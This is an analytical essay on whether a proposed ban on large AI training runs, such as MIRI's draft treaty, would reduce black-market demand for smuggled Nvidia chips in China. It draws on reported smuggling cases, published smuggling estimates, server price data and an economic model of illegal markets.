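# Would Outlawing Large AI Training Shrink the Black Market for Chips?

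## Banning the sale of chips and banning their use

AI chips are specialized processors that companies use in large numbers to build and run artificial intelligence models. The American firm Nvidia designs most of them. Since October 2022 the US government has restricted exports of the more powerful ones to China, and a black market has emerged in response. C4ADS (2026), a Washington research group that traces illicit trade, reported in September 2026 that restricted Nvidia chips were still reaching China, some through purchases by universities.

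A different kind of law, which no government has yet adopted, would forbid large-scale AI training no matter who owned the chips. Its supporters want to stop the development of dangerously capable AI. Under such a law, anyone who bought smuggled chips would also be committing an offence at home and would have to hide the machines for as long as they ran. It is unclear whether this would shrink the black market or leave it to more dangerous people.

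### Who breaks the law

The existing export controls are a supply-side ban. They penalize people for selling or shipping the chips, not for using them, and prosecutions target suppliers accordingly. *Diversion and resale* (2026), an attempt by the research institute Epoch AI to estimate the scale of the smuggling, describes the largest case so far. The US Department of Justice indicted several employees of the server maker Supermicro for allegedly diverting $2.5 billion worth of Nvidia chips to a pass-through company, which sent servers on to China.

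Selling export-controlled chips is not illegal inside China, as Epoch AI points out, and no comparable Chinese law stops companies from buying or using them. Quartz reported that Chinese firms planned to install more than 115,000 restricted Nvidia chips in some three dozen data centers in the country's western deserts. Such data centers are hard to hide, and US export law gives their owners little reason to hide them.

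The contrast is not absolute. Washington can put a foreign company on a trade blacklist, as it did with Huawei in 2019, so a buyer may lose future supplies even though nobody arrests him. Beijing can also approve some chip imports and refuse others, or make approval depend on buying Chinese chips as well, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (2026). But these rules govern what enters the country, and Beijing uses them to build up its domestic industry.

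In January 2026 the US government also replaced part of its ban with a 25 percent tariff and a cap on quantity. *The economics of compute export controls* calls this change right in direction but wrong in size. Chinese buyers can now buy Nvidia's H200 under licence. The Institute for Security and Technology warns that the licence terms are hard to audit or enforce once the chips are in China, which is the weakness of any export rule that tries to control from abroad how chips are used.

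A use ban makes the training itself illegal. A smuggler's legal risk mostly ends when he delivers the chips, but a use ban would put the buyer at risk from then on, for as long as he runs them. He has to run them in a building that needs power, cooling and staff, and that his own country's police could investigate if they were willing to.

### Chips, operations and training runs

Training builds a model from data, and inference runs a finished model, for instance to answer a user's question. Both use the same chips. Analysts usually measure a training run by the total number of arithmetic operations it takes, counted in FLOP (floating-point operations). Since chips differ in speed, analysts convert them into H100-equivalents (H100e). One H100e is the computing capacity of one Nvidia H100, a chip that cost around $30,000 in 2025.

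The most powerful models need large numbers of such chips for months. *What Would It Take to Shut Down Global AI Development?*, an online supplement to the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, compares one chip's power draw to that of an average American home, and the power draw of a data center with hundreds of thousands of chips to that of a small city.

An H100 working at a realistic pace performs roughly 10^15 useful operations per second, so the length of a training run in seconds is its total number of operations divided by the product of 10^15 and the number of chips. A run of 10^24 FLOP would take sixteen chips about 6.3 × 10^7 seconds, or two years, and a thousand chips under two weeks.

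### The MIRI draft

The most detailed published proposal for a ban comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American non-profit that expects superhuman AI built with present methods to end in human extinction. In November 2025 its governance team published a full treaty text, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025). It proposes a coalition led by the United States and China that would halt progress toward superhuman AI, possibly for decades. The team concedes that the political will for such an agreement does not exist today.

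The draft bans training runs above 10^24 FLOP. Anyone planning a run between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP must report it in advance, hand over the code, give inspectors access to the data, and wait for written approval from American and Chinese inspectors on site, either of whom can refuse. Runs below 10^22 FLOP need no permission. Nobody may put more than 10^23 FLOP of further training into an existing model.

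These limits are low. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model, took about 3 × 10^24 FLOP. MIRI's *Summary* of the agreement estimates that GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, took more than 10^25. Scher and colleagues chose the limits to leave a margin for better algorithms. They cite an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given level of ability falls by a factor of three each year. The draft restricts AI research for the same reason.

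Running existing models stays legal. A company could keep selling access to the chatbots of 2025 indefinitely, as long as the chips were in a monitored facility.

That proviso applies to any group of chips with more than 16 H100e of computing capacity, or the equivalent in memory. Three eight-chip H100 servers in the same building are over the line. So is a set of machines in different places if fast links join them, a clause meant to stop people from splitting a cluster on paper and training across the pieces. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, and MIRI compares a cluster of that size to what a well-funded university lab owns. The figure follows from the training limits, as the times that Scher and colleagues calculate make clear:

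| Cluster size (H100e) | Time to reach 10^22 FLOP | Time to reach 10^24 FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 7.3 days | 2 years |
| 100 | 1.2 days | 117 days |
| 1,000 | about 3 hours | 11.7 days |
| 10,000 | about 17 minutes | 1.2 days |

An owner who stays under the chip limit can exceed the monitoring threshold in a week but would need two years of continuous running to reach the prohibited threshold. With a hundred chips, reaching the prohibited threshold takes less than four months. A cluster can therefore be worth hiding even if it is far smaller than the desert sites in western China.

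### What the buyer would face

An agreement of this kind restricts the supply of chips, outlaws their use for large AI training, and requires owners to register them. People who discuss "a ban" tend to treat these three measures as one, but only the limit on training and the registration requirement apply to buyers.

The supply rules resemble today's export controls on a larger scale. Inspectors would follow each new chip from the factory to a declared site, and factories they could not monitor would have to stop making AI chips. Sales to countries outside the agreement would face a presumption of denial. These rules affect smugglers, who have to get chips out of the monitored supply chain.

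The limit on training applies to the buyer, but by itself it would be hard to enforce. Inference stays legal and uses the same hardware, so the owner of a large cluster could claim to be running only old models, and the police would have to establish what the chips had computed. Scher and colleagues think that checking this reliably currently requires inspectors with physical access to the machines.

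Registration closes that gap. Within 120 days of the agreement taking effect, each country would have to list every group of chips above the limit, with locations, quantities and serial numbers where available, and update the list every 90 days. Any transfer of chips would need 14 days' notice and approval. An unlisted cluster would be a violation even if it had never trained anything, so inspectors could establish a violation by finding the hardware. The draft also suggests looking for unlisted clusters by rewarding and protecting whistleblowers, monitoring the black market and the chip repair trade, and running sting operations in which police pose as buyers or sellers.

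However, the text binds states. Each government promises to outlaw the forbidden training runs and to bring the clusters on its territory under monitoring, so a private buyer's penalty would depend on what that government enacts and how hard it looks for violations. A state that wanted a secret project could buy the chips itself.

One feature of the draft that complicates any prediction about demand is its exemption for small holdings. Up to 16 H100 equivalents may stay outside the monitored facilities. A laboratory with a single smuggled eight-chip H100 server would therefore be in roughly the same position as a Chinese buyer today, because the sale would break the rules but owning the server and using it for permitted work would not. MIRI considered registering every such chip but decided against it because it expected few to remain outside the facilities. Another page on the book's website,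 *But you're advocating control of how many advanced AI computer chips individuals can own*, proposes a limit nearer eight.

The draft would also reopen a legal market. Chip sales within and between member states would carry a presumption of approval. If China joined, a Chinese company could legally buy chips for inference and put them in a monitored building, so it would have little reason to use a smuggler. Some of today's black-market demand would therefore disappear even if buyers did not fear punishment. How much would depend on supply, since the United States and China could also cap annual chip production, and a tight cap would leave legitimate buyers short again.

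Not every such proposal uses MIRI's combination. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares the enforcement measures in eight proposals. Seven include a register of chip locations and four require approval before training, but only two contain any measure for detecting illegal trade in chips.

### Fewer buyers, or worse ones

The argument that a use ban would greatly reduce demand for smuggled chips starts from why people buy them. A company that pays a smuggler's price today does so to run a business. It can advertise the resulting model, show investors the data center and hire engineers who list the work on their CVs. Under a use ban, all of that would become evidence. The model itself might also be evidence, if it could do things that no lawful training run could have produced. Any technician could inform on the company, any seller could be an undercover police officer,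 and these risks would last as long as the cluster did. Secrecy would remove most of the ways to make money from the chips, and a monitored data center would offer a legal and cheaper route to the rest. On this view, the ban would not need to catch many people, because few would find the chips worth buying.

Nobody seems to have published that argument in full, though parts of it appear across the literature. The opposing argument is more familiar. Critics of an AI pause have long warned that it would drive work underground or toward less scrupulous developers and less cooperative states. *AI pause will likely backfire* doubts that a global pause could achieve its supporters' goals, and adds that the system needed to enforce one would raise the risk of permanent tyranny. *Chip production policy won't matter as much as you'd think* repeats the economists' saying that a ban is usually just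 a large tax, and predicts smuggling as long as it remains hugely profitable.

The strongest version of the pessimistic case is about the buyers who would remain after ordinary companies left the market. If the rest of the world had stopped at 10^24 FLOP, a secret run beyond that point would offer a lead that no amount of money could buy in an open race, and a government or a determined group might pay almost anything for it. Such buyers could come from anywhere. American and European developers who now train large models legally would have to break the law to continue, so the ban would itself create some black-market demand. Higher prices and longer sentences would also drive out amateur smugglers and leave the trade to people used to bribery and prison.

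Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* compares chip rules to drug laws. The essay defends Plan A, a proposal for a US–China deal that would license and monitor AI training and let it advance slowly. It grants that the ban on cocaine led to Mexican cartels and Colombian paramilitaries, but argues that chip rules would look more like US rules for controlled medicines such as Xanax, under which factories and pharmacies register and submit to inspection and a month's supply still costs $14. Its author guesses that the rules would add a few percent to the price of a chip.

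Much of the difference between cocaine and Xanax is that patients can get Xanax legally. Under MIRI's draft, a company that needs chips for inference could also get them legally, but a developer set on training a more powerful model would, like a cocaine user, have no legal supplier. Plan A keeps a legal path open for that developer too, so the essay's reassurance only partly applies to an outright training ban.

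There appears to be no published estimate of the net effect. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), a research agenda, lists chip smuggling and the time a state would need to build a covert data center among its open problems. Koopmanschap and Barten consider only technical feasibility, leaving out commercial and legal frictions. Epoch AI counts chips that moved under the current rules, when buyers had no need to hide.

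Both predictions could come true, since one is about how many chips people would buy and the other is about who would end up with them. Scher and colleagues write that the danger depends on the absolute number of unmonitored chips as well as their share of the world's stock. By that standard, a steep fall in sales would be reassuring only if the chips still being sold were too few or too scattered for a prohibited training run.

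## How the chip black market works when buyers need not hide

A smuggled server usually starts as a legal purchase outside China. Mint's *Chinese buyers are ordering Nvidia's newest AI chips, defying US curbs* reproduces the account Chinese resellers gave the Wall Street Journal of their methods in March 2025. The resellers used companies registered abroad to buy servers from firms in Malaysia, Vietnam and Taiwan. Those firms, among them data-center operators and authorized Nvidia customers, ordered servers for their own use and resold some to China. For inspections, some resellers printed the missing machines' serial numbers onto older equipment and presented that instead.

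People hide this part of the trade because US law can reach it. In the Supermicro case, prosecutors say that the pass-through company could not have stored or used most of the $2.5 billion worth of servers it bought, and that a network of brokers sent them on to China. It is less certain how many arrived. Epoch AI notes that the only explicit claim in the indictment is for $510 million worth, from April and May 2025, though other passages suggest that prosecutors believe at least half of the total reached China.

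The evidence on Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company founded in 2023, is weaker. The company imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, but Nvidia could account for only about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites. 정 (2026), in *美가 막은 엔비디아 AI칩, 어떻게 中으로 흘러갔나*, summarizes a Financial Times investigation that traced the purchases to Inspur, a Chinese server maker on the US trade blacklist. Inspur's American affiliate was not on the list, so it could still buy from Nvidia, and it sold the hardware to Megaspeed's Malaysian arm. The newspaper's sources said many of the chips went to China. Reuters later examined 110 of Megaspeed's internal contract approvals, covering $13.3 billion of hardware, and according to Mint's *Inside Megaspeed's $13.3 billion AI deals*, they contain no evidence of delivery to China. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing.

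Nvidia says it blocked sales to Megaspeed in mid-2025. But Megaspeed received more than $800 million of equipment with Nvidia chips over the next eight months, according to shipping records cited in a New York Times investigation, which The Business Times ran as *Nvidia ignored warning signs as Chinese chip smuggling fears rose*. The US government did not add Megaspeed to its trade blacklist until November 2026.

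At first, couriers carried small numbers of chips into China by hand. Traders now move whole servers and handle the customs paperwork and foreign payments. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, used to argue that the largest systems were too bulky to smuggle. In August 2026, Taiwanese authorities charged a group that included an Nvidia employee with smuggling such systems, using forklifts and shipping containers. The Straits Times' *How the Nvidia scandal exposes Chinese access to US chips* reports that on 3 December Huang told a Senate committee he believed people were smuggling computers containing Nvidia chips.

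### On the Chinese side of the border

Once the server is in China, anyone may trade it as long as the taxes are paid. The Financial Times found sellers advertising restricted chips on the social media apps Douyin and Xiaohongshu in 2025, and some compared the supply to a seafood market, according to Tom's Hardware's *Chinese companies allegedly smuggled in $1bn worth of Nvidia AI chips*. In late 2026, a Washington Post correspondent at Shenzhen's Huaqiangbei electronics market talked to a seller named Wu, who made a few calls and quoted about $3 million for a server with eight B300s, then Nvidia's top chip. Tom's Hardware's *Export-banned Nvidia Blackwell B300 servers are openly for sale in China* adds that another seller there had customers from Russia and Iran, which are also under US controls.

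The orders can be large. Deccan Herald's *With smugglers and front companies, China is skirting US AI bans*, a reprint of a 2024 New York Times investigation, describes a vendor whose customers ordered 200 or 300 chips at a time. Another business owner showed reporters photographs and messages about a $103 million shipment of more than 2,000 chips. Epoch AI's collection of cases includes a $120 million order for a Chinese electrical appliance maker, so big that Nvidia sent its own staff to check the installation.

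Because nobody inside China needs to be careful, the trade attracts people with no experience of it. The Chinese magazine Caijing found gold dealers, former bitcoin miners and beauty-salon owners working as chip brokers. 世界新聞網's *中國網紅秀Nvidia禁售伺服器 喊價300萬元 比美國貴5倍* describes a broker who flew from Nanjing to Shenzhen on a tip that someone had B300 servers for sale. He found forty or fifty people waiting in a lobby, and everyone he asked was also a broker. Fraud is common enough that people in the trade warned the New York Post about it, and Hindustan Times' *Nvidia's restricted AI servers advertised for $3 million in China* cautions that many online sellers may be middlemen or scammers.

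Some sellers want a deposit before showing the goods. Buyers can protect themselves with a contract and an escrow account, in which a third party holds the money until delivery. One customer in Shanghai put about $3 million into escrow in January 2025 for more than a dozen servers, and the vendor planned to ship them by mid-March. If owning the servers were a crime, that customer could not sue over a bad delivery.

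Many users rent servers instead of buying them. In 2024, Chinese data centers were renting out machines with eight A100s, an older Nvidia chip, for about $6 an hour, compared with about $10 in the United States, according to Financial Times figures cited in GZERO Media's *When banned US chips are cheaper in China*. The Financial Times also found data centers advertising their chips. A data center that can advertise can keep its machines busy with many small customers. A hidden cluster couldn't take on that many, because each new customer would be another person who knew about it.

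By April 2026 a B300 server rented for as much as 190,000 yuan a month on a one-year contract, according to a Reuters report in The Standard, *Prices of Nvidia's B300 server at US$1 million in China*. A server then sold for about 7 million yuan, so the owner would need roughly three years of rent to recover the purchase price, not counting electricity. Few people would make that investment if they expected to be caught within a year.

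The same Reuters report has a little evidence of how buyers respond to legal risk. Many Chinese technology companies avoid owning Nvidia hardware because they fear US sanctions, but they still use chips that someone else owns. A use ban would make that harder, since a company that trained a forbidden model on rented chips would be breaking the law along with the chips' owner.

Owners can even borrow against the machines. unwire.hk's *Nvidia GB300 NVL72 據報現身上海 出口管制成效再受質疑* (2026) summarizes a Bloomberg report on Shanghai Shuoyao, a company that borrowed 96 million yuan from a local bank against Nvidia GB300 NVL72 equipment. The GB300 NVL72 is a two-meter rack of 72 chips that can weigh more than 1.5 tonnes and needs a US license for export to China. The bank filed a rack's serial number with a Chinese regulator. The loan papers do not show how the rack reached Shanghai or whether the US had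 licensed its export, so it may not have been smuggled. But neither the borrower nor the bank saw a need to hide it from the Chinese authorities.

Public institutions leave similar traces. In government records from July 2025 to January 2026, C4ADS found Chinese universities and research institutes buying at least 56 restricted Nvidia chips for $1.7 million. The chips were part of much larger contracts and came through companies without credentials, which may reflect some caution toward American investigators, but the documents still named them. That is a tiny fraction of the estimated total trade, but C4ADS counted only chips that the records mention explicitly.

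Repairs are the main difficulty that buyers still face when they can operate openly, because Nvidia refuses to service diverted systems. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* leaves open how well other engineers can fix them, and therefore how much of the smuggled hardware is usable in large clusters. Owners in China can at least hire these engineers openly, since the work is legal there.

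### How many chips

In April 2026, Epoch AI published an estimate that smugglers had brought 660,000 H100-equivalents into China through the end of 2025, with a 90 percent interval of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The central figure is about a third of China's computing capacity and 3 percent of the world's. At the top of the interval, most of China's AI capacity would be smuggled.

The researchers reasoned that every black-market chip that reaches a Chinese user must first leave a legitimate supply chain and then change hands in China. They therefore estimated the number of these chips twice, once at each of these stages.

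To estimate how many chips were diverted, Epoch AI added up every public allegation from 2024 and 2025, except attempts known to have failed. The total was about 282,000 H100e, nine tenths of it from the Supermicro and Megaspeed cases. Epoch AI then reduced this total, because some allegations may be false or exaggerated and some chips may never have arrived, and scaled it up to account for undetected smuggling. The scaling affects the estimate most. If investigators find a quarter of all diverted chips, which is roughly Epoch AI's central assumption, the true total is four times what they have found. At a detection rate of 10 percent it is ten times, and at 80 percent it is 1.25 times. Nobody has measured the detection rate for chips, so the central assumption draws on rates for tax evasion and corporate fraud. The model's median estimate is about 530,000 H100e.

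The resale estimate multiplies the number of vendors in China by the number of chips each one sells. Journalists counted more than 70 distributors in one 2024 investigation and nearly 100 in another, and Epoch AI used a range of 38 to 150 for that year. Sales per vendor are much less certain. The range is about 200 to 12,000 chips a year, with a higher upper limit for April to July 2025, when the US government had stopped sales of the H20, a weaker chip that Nvidia made for China. One dealer reportedly sold almost $400 million worth of chips in those months. The median estimate is about 700,000 chips.

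The vendor count misses companies that arrange their own smuggling, so the researchers had to guess how much of the trade passes through brokers. They settled on 82 percent, with a 90 percent interval of 57 to 96. They therefore raised the resale figure by a little over a fifth, though a share of 57 percent would have raised it by three quarters. They chose a high share because the known diversion cases all went through middlemen and because China has a thriving market in which selling the chips is legal.

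A use ban would undermine this assumption. Brokers would stop advertising, and large buyers would have more reason to deal directly with a supplier they trusted. A researcher who then counted vendors would find few, whether or not the number of smuggled chips had fallen, so a low count would be poor evidence that the ban had worked.

There are two other estimates. Grunewald and Fist at the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, estimated how many chips were smuggled in 2024, and ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology policy, extended their work to 2025. The table gives medians and 90 percent intervals in H100e, using Epoch AI's conversion of the CNAS figure.

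| Estimate | 2024 | 2025 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNAS | 103,000 (13,000–599,000) | – | – |
| ChinaTalk | 140,000, taken from CNAS | 312,000 (176,000–565,000) | 452,000 (194,000–1.3 million) |
| Epoch AI | 159,000 (64,000–419,000) | 480,000 (189,000–1.3 million) | 660,000 (290,000–1.6 million) |

The CNAS estimate was 140,000 physical chips, some of them older A100s. ChinaTalk counted each as a full H100, so its 2024 figure is higher. The 2025 gap comes largely from Epoch AI's assumption that about half the chips were from Nvidia's newer Blackwell generation, each worth roughly two and a half H100s.

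All three intervals overlap, but this is weaker support for the estimates than it seems, because ChinaTalk started from the CNAS figure and Epoch AI's resale model uses the CNAS method and some of its numbers. The estimates also depend on which cases are discovered. ChinaTalk's simulation gave 240,000 H100e for 2025 before the Supermicro indictment, and adding that case raised the figure to 312,000.

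These totals exclude chips that Chinese companies rent abroad. ChinaTalk put those at about a million H100e, more than twice its estimate of smuggled chips, though it considers this the least certain number in its calculation.

### The price of a B300 server

The best-documented price is for a server with eight B300 chips, which Nvidia and its partners began shipping in September 2025. All the figures come from traders' quotes, and this report relies on other outlets' accounts of several of the original articles. *Nvidia's banned AI servers are selling for $1.1 million* (Thubron) relays reporting by the Financial Times. Freedom Bunker reposts an article by the financial blog ZeroHedge on the South China Morning Post's figures. *Nvidia cracks down on overseas cloud AI GPU rentals for China* (Downing, 2026) gives the only price from the days just before Washington changed its rules on renting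 chips.

| Date | Price in China | US price given | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late 2025 | 4 million yuan | $500,000 | Reuters, in The Standard |
| April 2026 | 7 million yuan ($1 million) | $550,000 | Reuters, in The Standard |
| June 2026 | over 8 million yuan ($1.1 million) | $400,000 | Financial Times, via Thubron |
| 9 November 2026 | $2.8 million | – | Downing |
| Late November 2026 | $3–3.4 million | $500,000–600,000 | Washington Post, via Tom's Hardware |
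| Early December 2026 | 22 million yuan ($3 million) | $770,000–1.2 million | South China Morning Post, via Freedom Bunker |

The price in yuan rose five and a half times in about a year. The dollar figures are rougher, since reports from the same weeks used different exchange rates. One converted 22 million yuan to $3 million and another converted 23 million to $3.4 million.

The premium over the American price is harder to state because the reports give different prices for a B300 server in the United States. Prices there depend on the manufacturer and rose during the year. A Chinese price of $3 million is 2.5 times the highest American figure in the table and 7.5 times the lowest. The multiples within individual reports span a narrower range, from about 2.5 in the South China Morning Post to five or six in the Washington Post.

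At the end of 2025, by contrast, the premium was only around 15 percent, based on Reuters' figures. Earlier that year, the Financial Times had found a premium of about 50 percent on servers with the B200, the previous model. These premiums had to cover the smugglers' costs and their risk of prison, so smuggling was evidently cheap while American enforcement was loose and buyers had nothing to fear from their own police. The buyers' legal position at home was the same in December 2026, so the rise in the premium since the end of 2025 must have other causes.

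### Why the price rose

Reuters' sources blamed the first jump on scarcity. In March 2026 US authorities prosecuted a co-founder of Supermicro, and black-market supply began to shrink. No H200s had been shipped legally by late April either, although Washington and Beijing had both approved the exports, and Tom's Hardware's *China black market Nvidia prices rocket in wake of smuggling crackdown* mentions a Chinese customs freeze on approved chips. The price of servers with the five-year-old A100 roughly tripled, to as much as 600,000 yuan. A crackdown on B300 smuggling does not remove the A100s already in China, so this increase came from buyers who could not get or afford anything better.

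Chinese companies also needed more computing. Morgan Stanley estimated that Chinese models' share of the world's token usage, a measure of how much text AI models process, rose from 5 percent to 32 percent in the year to March 2026. Three leading Chinese developers reported usage up to six or seven times higher in February and March than in December. All three would have wanted more chips even without enforcement against smugglers.

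In November the United States closed the main legal alternative to the black market, which was renting chips abroad and using them remotely. Until then its rules controlled where a chip was shipped but not who logged in to it, so a company in Shenzhen could use a chip in Malaysia. According to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026), the Commerce Department had advised that renting out computing capacity fell outside export law because the provider ships nothing to the customer. Reuters' *How China got access to Nvidia's AI chips* reports that data centers for Chinese customers had multiplied in countries like Singapore.

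The department released the new rule on 16 November 2026, and it took effect three days later. It requires a license for chips going to any data center worldwide that gives a company based in China, or in another listed country, more than a set amount of computing. The limit, equivalent to about 750 H100s according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026), applies to a single data center or to several linked ones. The rule also requires licenses for advanced chips sent to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, with an exception for some American companies.

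This rule is closer to a use ban than the older controls are. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) points out that chips already installed abroad can come under the rule if their owner starts renting them to a covered customer. But exporters and data-center operators are the ones who must get a license, and the Chinese customer still commits no offence at home. The limit is also far looser than MIRI's. At the speed assumed earlier, 750 H100s would reach 10^24 FLOP in about fifteen days.

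The rule could raise black-market prices by pushing customers who had rented chips abroad to look for them in China, and by making smuggling through Southeast Asia harder. Ten days after the rule's release, Nvidia told partners to stop shipping servers to four countries in the region. The displaced demand could be large. If a tenth of the capacity that ChinaTalk thinks Chinese companies were renting abroad turned into orders for smuggled chips, those orders would total about 100,000 H100e, or a fifth of Epoch AI's estimate for all smuggling in 2025.

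Most of the price rise came before the rule, however. Resellers who spoke to the South China Morning Post recalled a price of about 15 million yuan a few months before December, and Downing's $2.8 million figure is from a week before the rule was released. The rule may still have contributed to the rise. Lawyers had long expected it, so traders may have bought early, and Nvidia had already set its partners a 51 percent quota for non-Chinese customers on rentals abroad.

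After the rule, the hourly rent of a B300 in the United States fell from $7.72 in October to $7.19, and some multiyear rents reportedly dropped by 30 to 40 percent, mostly in Southeast Asia. So the rule did drive Chinese customers out of foreign data centers. How many of them then turned to smugglers is unknown, since they could instead use Huawei's chips, as Beijing wants, or do less computing. B200 rents were 28 percent higher in November than in May, according to 钛媒体's *11月英伟达B200现货租赁价格较半年前上涨28%*. If that figure reflects the world market, demand outside China grew, but far too little to explain why the Chinese price nearly tripled between June and December. Demand within China may have grown faster.

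Separating the three causes would require a record of how many servers were sold, because scarcity raises the price and lowers sales, while growing demand raises both. Epoch AI's count stops at the end of 2025, and no comparable figure exists for 2026. The $3 million price could mean that many companies are buying or that a few desperate buyers are competing for the last machines. Reports of empty shelves and waits of several weeks make the second somewhat more likely, although sellers have a reason to tell customers that stock is running out.

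By April, some companies had found B300 servers too expensive and were looking into renting instead. Others were willing to pay several times what the machines had cost in 2025, so a moderate increase in the smuggler's price would not have driven them away. But they were paying for chips they could run openly. Reuters' sources described technology companies looking for the cheapest way to run their models for paying customers, work that MIRI's draft would leave legal. The available reports do not show how much of the demand behind the $3 million price came from this kind of work.

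## What punishing the buyer does to price and quantity

The prices that traders quote in Shenzhen cover only p, the money a buyer pays the seller for a server. Under a use ban, his full price would be p + k, where k is the cost of hiding the server plus the expected punishment. The expected punishment is the penalty multiplied by the chance of getting caught, so a one-in-ten chance of losing $20 million adds $2 million to k.

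In China today k is close to zero but not exactly zero. The Standard reported that many technology companies there keep Nvidia hardware off their own books for fear of US sanctions. A use ban would raise k for anyone who held more chips than the law allowed. MIRI's limit is 16 H100e, which one modern server can exceed. If each B300 is worth about two and a half H100s, a server with eight of them comes to about 20 H100e.

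If buyers respond only to the total cost of a server, including the cost of hiding it, an extra million dollars per server would reduce a company's order by the same amount whether the smuggler charged it or the company spent it on hiding the server. The smuggler receives the money only in the first case.

### Enforcement against sellers

The economists Becker, Murphy and Grossman (2006) worked out the consequences for illegal drugs in *The Market for Illegal Goods*. They split the full price of a drug in the same way, into the cost of supplying it and the cost the government imposes on users through inconvenience or punishment. They first consider a government that pursues only suppliers, as the United States mostly does with chips.

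Their basic model has many competing suppliers who all face the same cost per unit, however much they sell. Competition drives the price down to that cost, which includes the expected losses from seizures and prison, so on average suppliers make no profit beyond compensation for the risk. In a fuller version, a supplier pays c for the goods and A for avoiding detection, which includes the disadvantage of having no courts to enforce his contracts. With probability g, the police catch him, confiscate the goods and impose a penalty worth F. To break even, he has to charge this much for each unit he delivers:

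(c + A + gF) / (1 − g)

The formula divides by 1 − g because smugglers have to recover their losses on seized shipments from the ones that get through. Suppose, using invented figures, that a server costs $0.55 million, avoiding detection costs $0.25 million and the penalty is worth $2 million. The price is then $1.5 million if the police catch one shipment in five, and $2.7 million if they catch two in five.

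Whether the higher price raises or lowers suppliers' revenue depends on the price elasticity of demand, which is the percentage by which purchases fall when the price rises by one percent. If the price rises by 10 percent and the elasticity is 0.5, sales fall by about 5 percent and revenue rises by about 5 percent. If the elasticity is 1.5, sales fall by about 15 percent and revenue falls by about 5 percent. Becker and colleagues write this as ΔR = (1 + ε)Δc, where ΔR and Δc are the percentage changes in revenue and cost, and ε is the elasticity with its minus sign. Revenue rises whenever the elasticity, ignoring its sign, is below one.

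Since suppliers in this model make no profit on average, all the extra revenue goes into running the trade. A crackdown then draws more resources into smuggling even though people consume less. Becker and colleagues think this helps explain why drug traffickers can afford to corrupt governments. They say no estimate of the elasticity of demand for illegal drugs is reliable, but most are below one and the central figure is about one half.

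The Chinese end of the chip trade fits the assumption of competition fairly well, since journalists found dozens of distributors and many brokers. The other end may not, because the Supermicro and Megaspeed cases made up nine tenths of the diversion that Epoch AI could document. The result still holds if one cartel controls the whole supply and the elasticity is the same at every price. But a cartel would never leave the price where the elasticity was below one, since it could earn more by selling fewer servers at a higher price. If a few large suppliers control the flow of chips, they have probably pushed the price up to where demand is elastic, and a further crackdown would cut their revenue.

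### A worked example

Take a market in which smugglers sell 100 servers at $3 million each, roughly the price in late 2026. Set k at zero and the elasticity at 0.5, the central figure for drugs, and assume that it stays the same at every price. Sellers take in $300 million. If p and k are in millions of dollars, the number of servers sold is

100 × ((p + k) / 3)^(−0.5)

Suppose enforcement against sellers doubles p to $6 million. Sales fall to 71 servers, but revenue rises to $424 million, which is the outcome that critics of prohibition worry about.

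If the government also pursues buyers, and k rises from zero to $6 million, the full price reaches $12 million, four times where it started. Sales fall to 50 and revenue returns to $300 million. The buyers still bear a total cost of $600 million, but half of it consists of hiding costs and expected punishment, which smugglers don't collect. (A criminal group that rented out hidden, guarded buildings as well as selling servers would collect some of that half too.)

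The table adds two cases in which the government pursues only buyers. Amounts are in millions of dollars.

| Case | p | k | Servers sold | Sellers' revenue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 3 | 0 | 100 | 300 |
| Police pursue sellers and the price doubles | 6 | 0 | 71 | 424 |
| Police pursue sellers and buyers | 6 | 6 | 50 | 300 |
| Police pursue only buyers, constant supply cost | 3 | 6 | 58 | 173 |
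| Police pursue only buyers, rising supply cost | 1.85 | 6 | 62 | 115 |

If smugglers can supply any number of servers at the same cost, p stays at $3 million and they sell fewer. In the last row, each additional server costs more to smuggle than the one before, and smugglers deliver 10 percent fewer servers when the price falls by 10 percent. Weak demand then pushes the price down to about $1.85 million. Sales fall slightly less than in the row above, because the lower price partly offsets the buyers' hiding costs, but sellers earn less.

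Becker and colleagues derive the same relationship for any cost k imposed on users. The more steeply supply costs rise, the less a given k reduces sales and the more of that cost sellers bear through a lower price. In either case, pursuing buyers does not raise the price that existing customers pay the smuggler.

### Where the higher price comes from

Critics who expect a training ban to make smuggling more lucrative are usually thinking of a higher price. In this model, the higher price comes from restricting supply. MIRI's draft would also restrict supply, so p could rise a great deal under such an agreement. But it would rise because chips were harder to divert, and tighter export controls could have the same effect without a ban on use.

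In practice the two kinds of enforcement overlap. If China banned unregistered clusters, it would presumably also punish anyone who knowingly supplied one, and dealers who now sell openly would have to screen each customer for undercover police. Both would raise p. So a use ban is partly a new supply-side ban in the buyer's country, and only the penalties on buyers push the smuggler's price down.

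How far penalties on buyers would push down the price depends on how fast smugglers' costs rise with volume. *GATE* (2025), an economic model of AI automation, treats the cost of computing power as roughly constant for small purchases but steeply rising at world scale, because the semiconductor industry cannot expand quickly. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, calculates that if the supply of one type of memory is fixed, making 100,000 H200s for China could delay about 75,000 of Nvidia's faster B200s. But smuggled chips make up only around 3 percent of the world's computing capacity, so the price of a server in America would hardly change if smugglers bought fewer.

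The cost of smuggling each server is more likely to rise with volume. The first few hundred servers can take the easiest route, perhaps through a data-center operator who asks no questions, but later ones need riskier routes and less reliable people. When demand falls, the suppliers with the highest costs leave first and the price drops, so even the most skilled smugglers earn less on each server.

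Punishing sellers, by contrast, can raise profits for those who remain. Becker and colleagues advise governments to concentrate on small, weak suppliers, because driving them out raises the price and so reduces consumption at the lowest cost. They accept that stronger suppliers then make more money. For chips, following that advice would mean fewer servers reaching buyers and higher profits for the smugglers best at avoiding the police.

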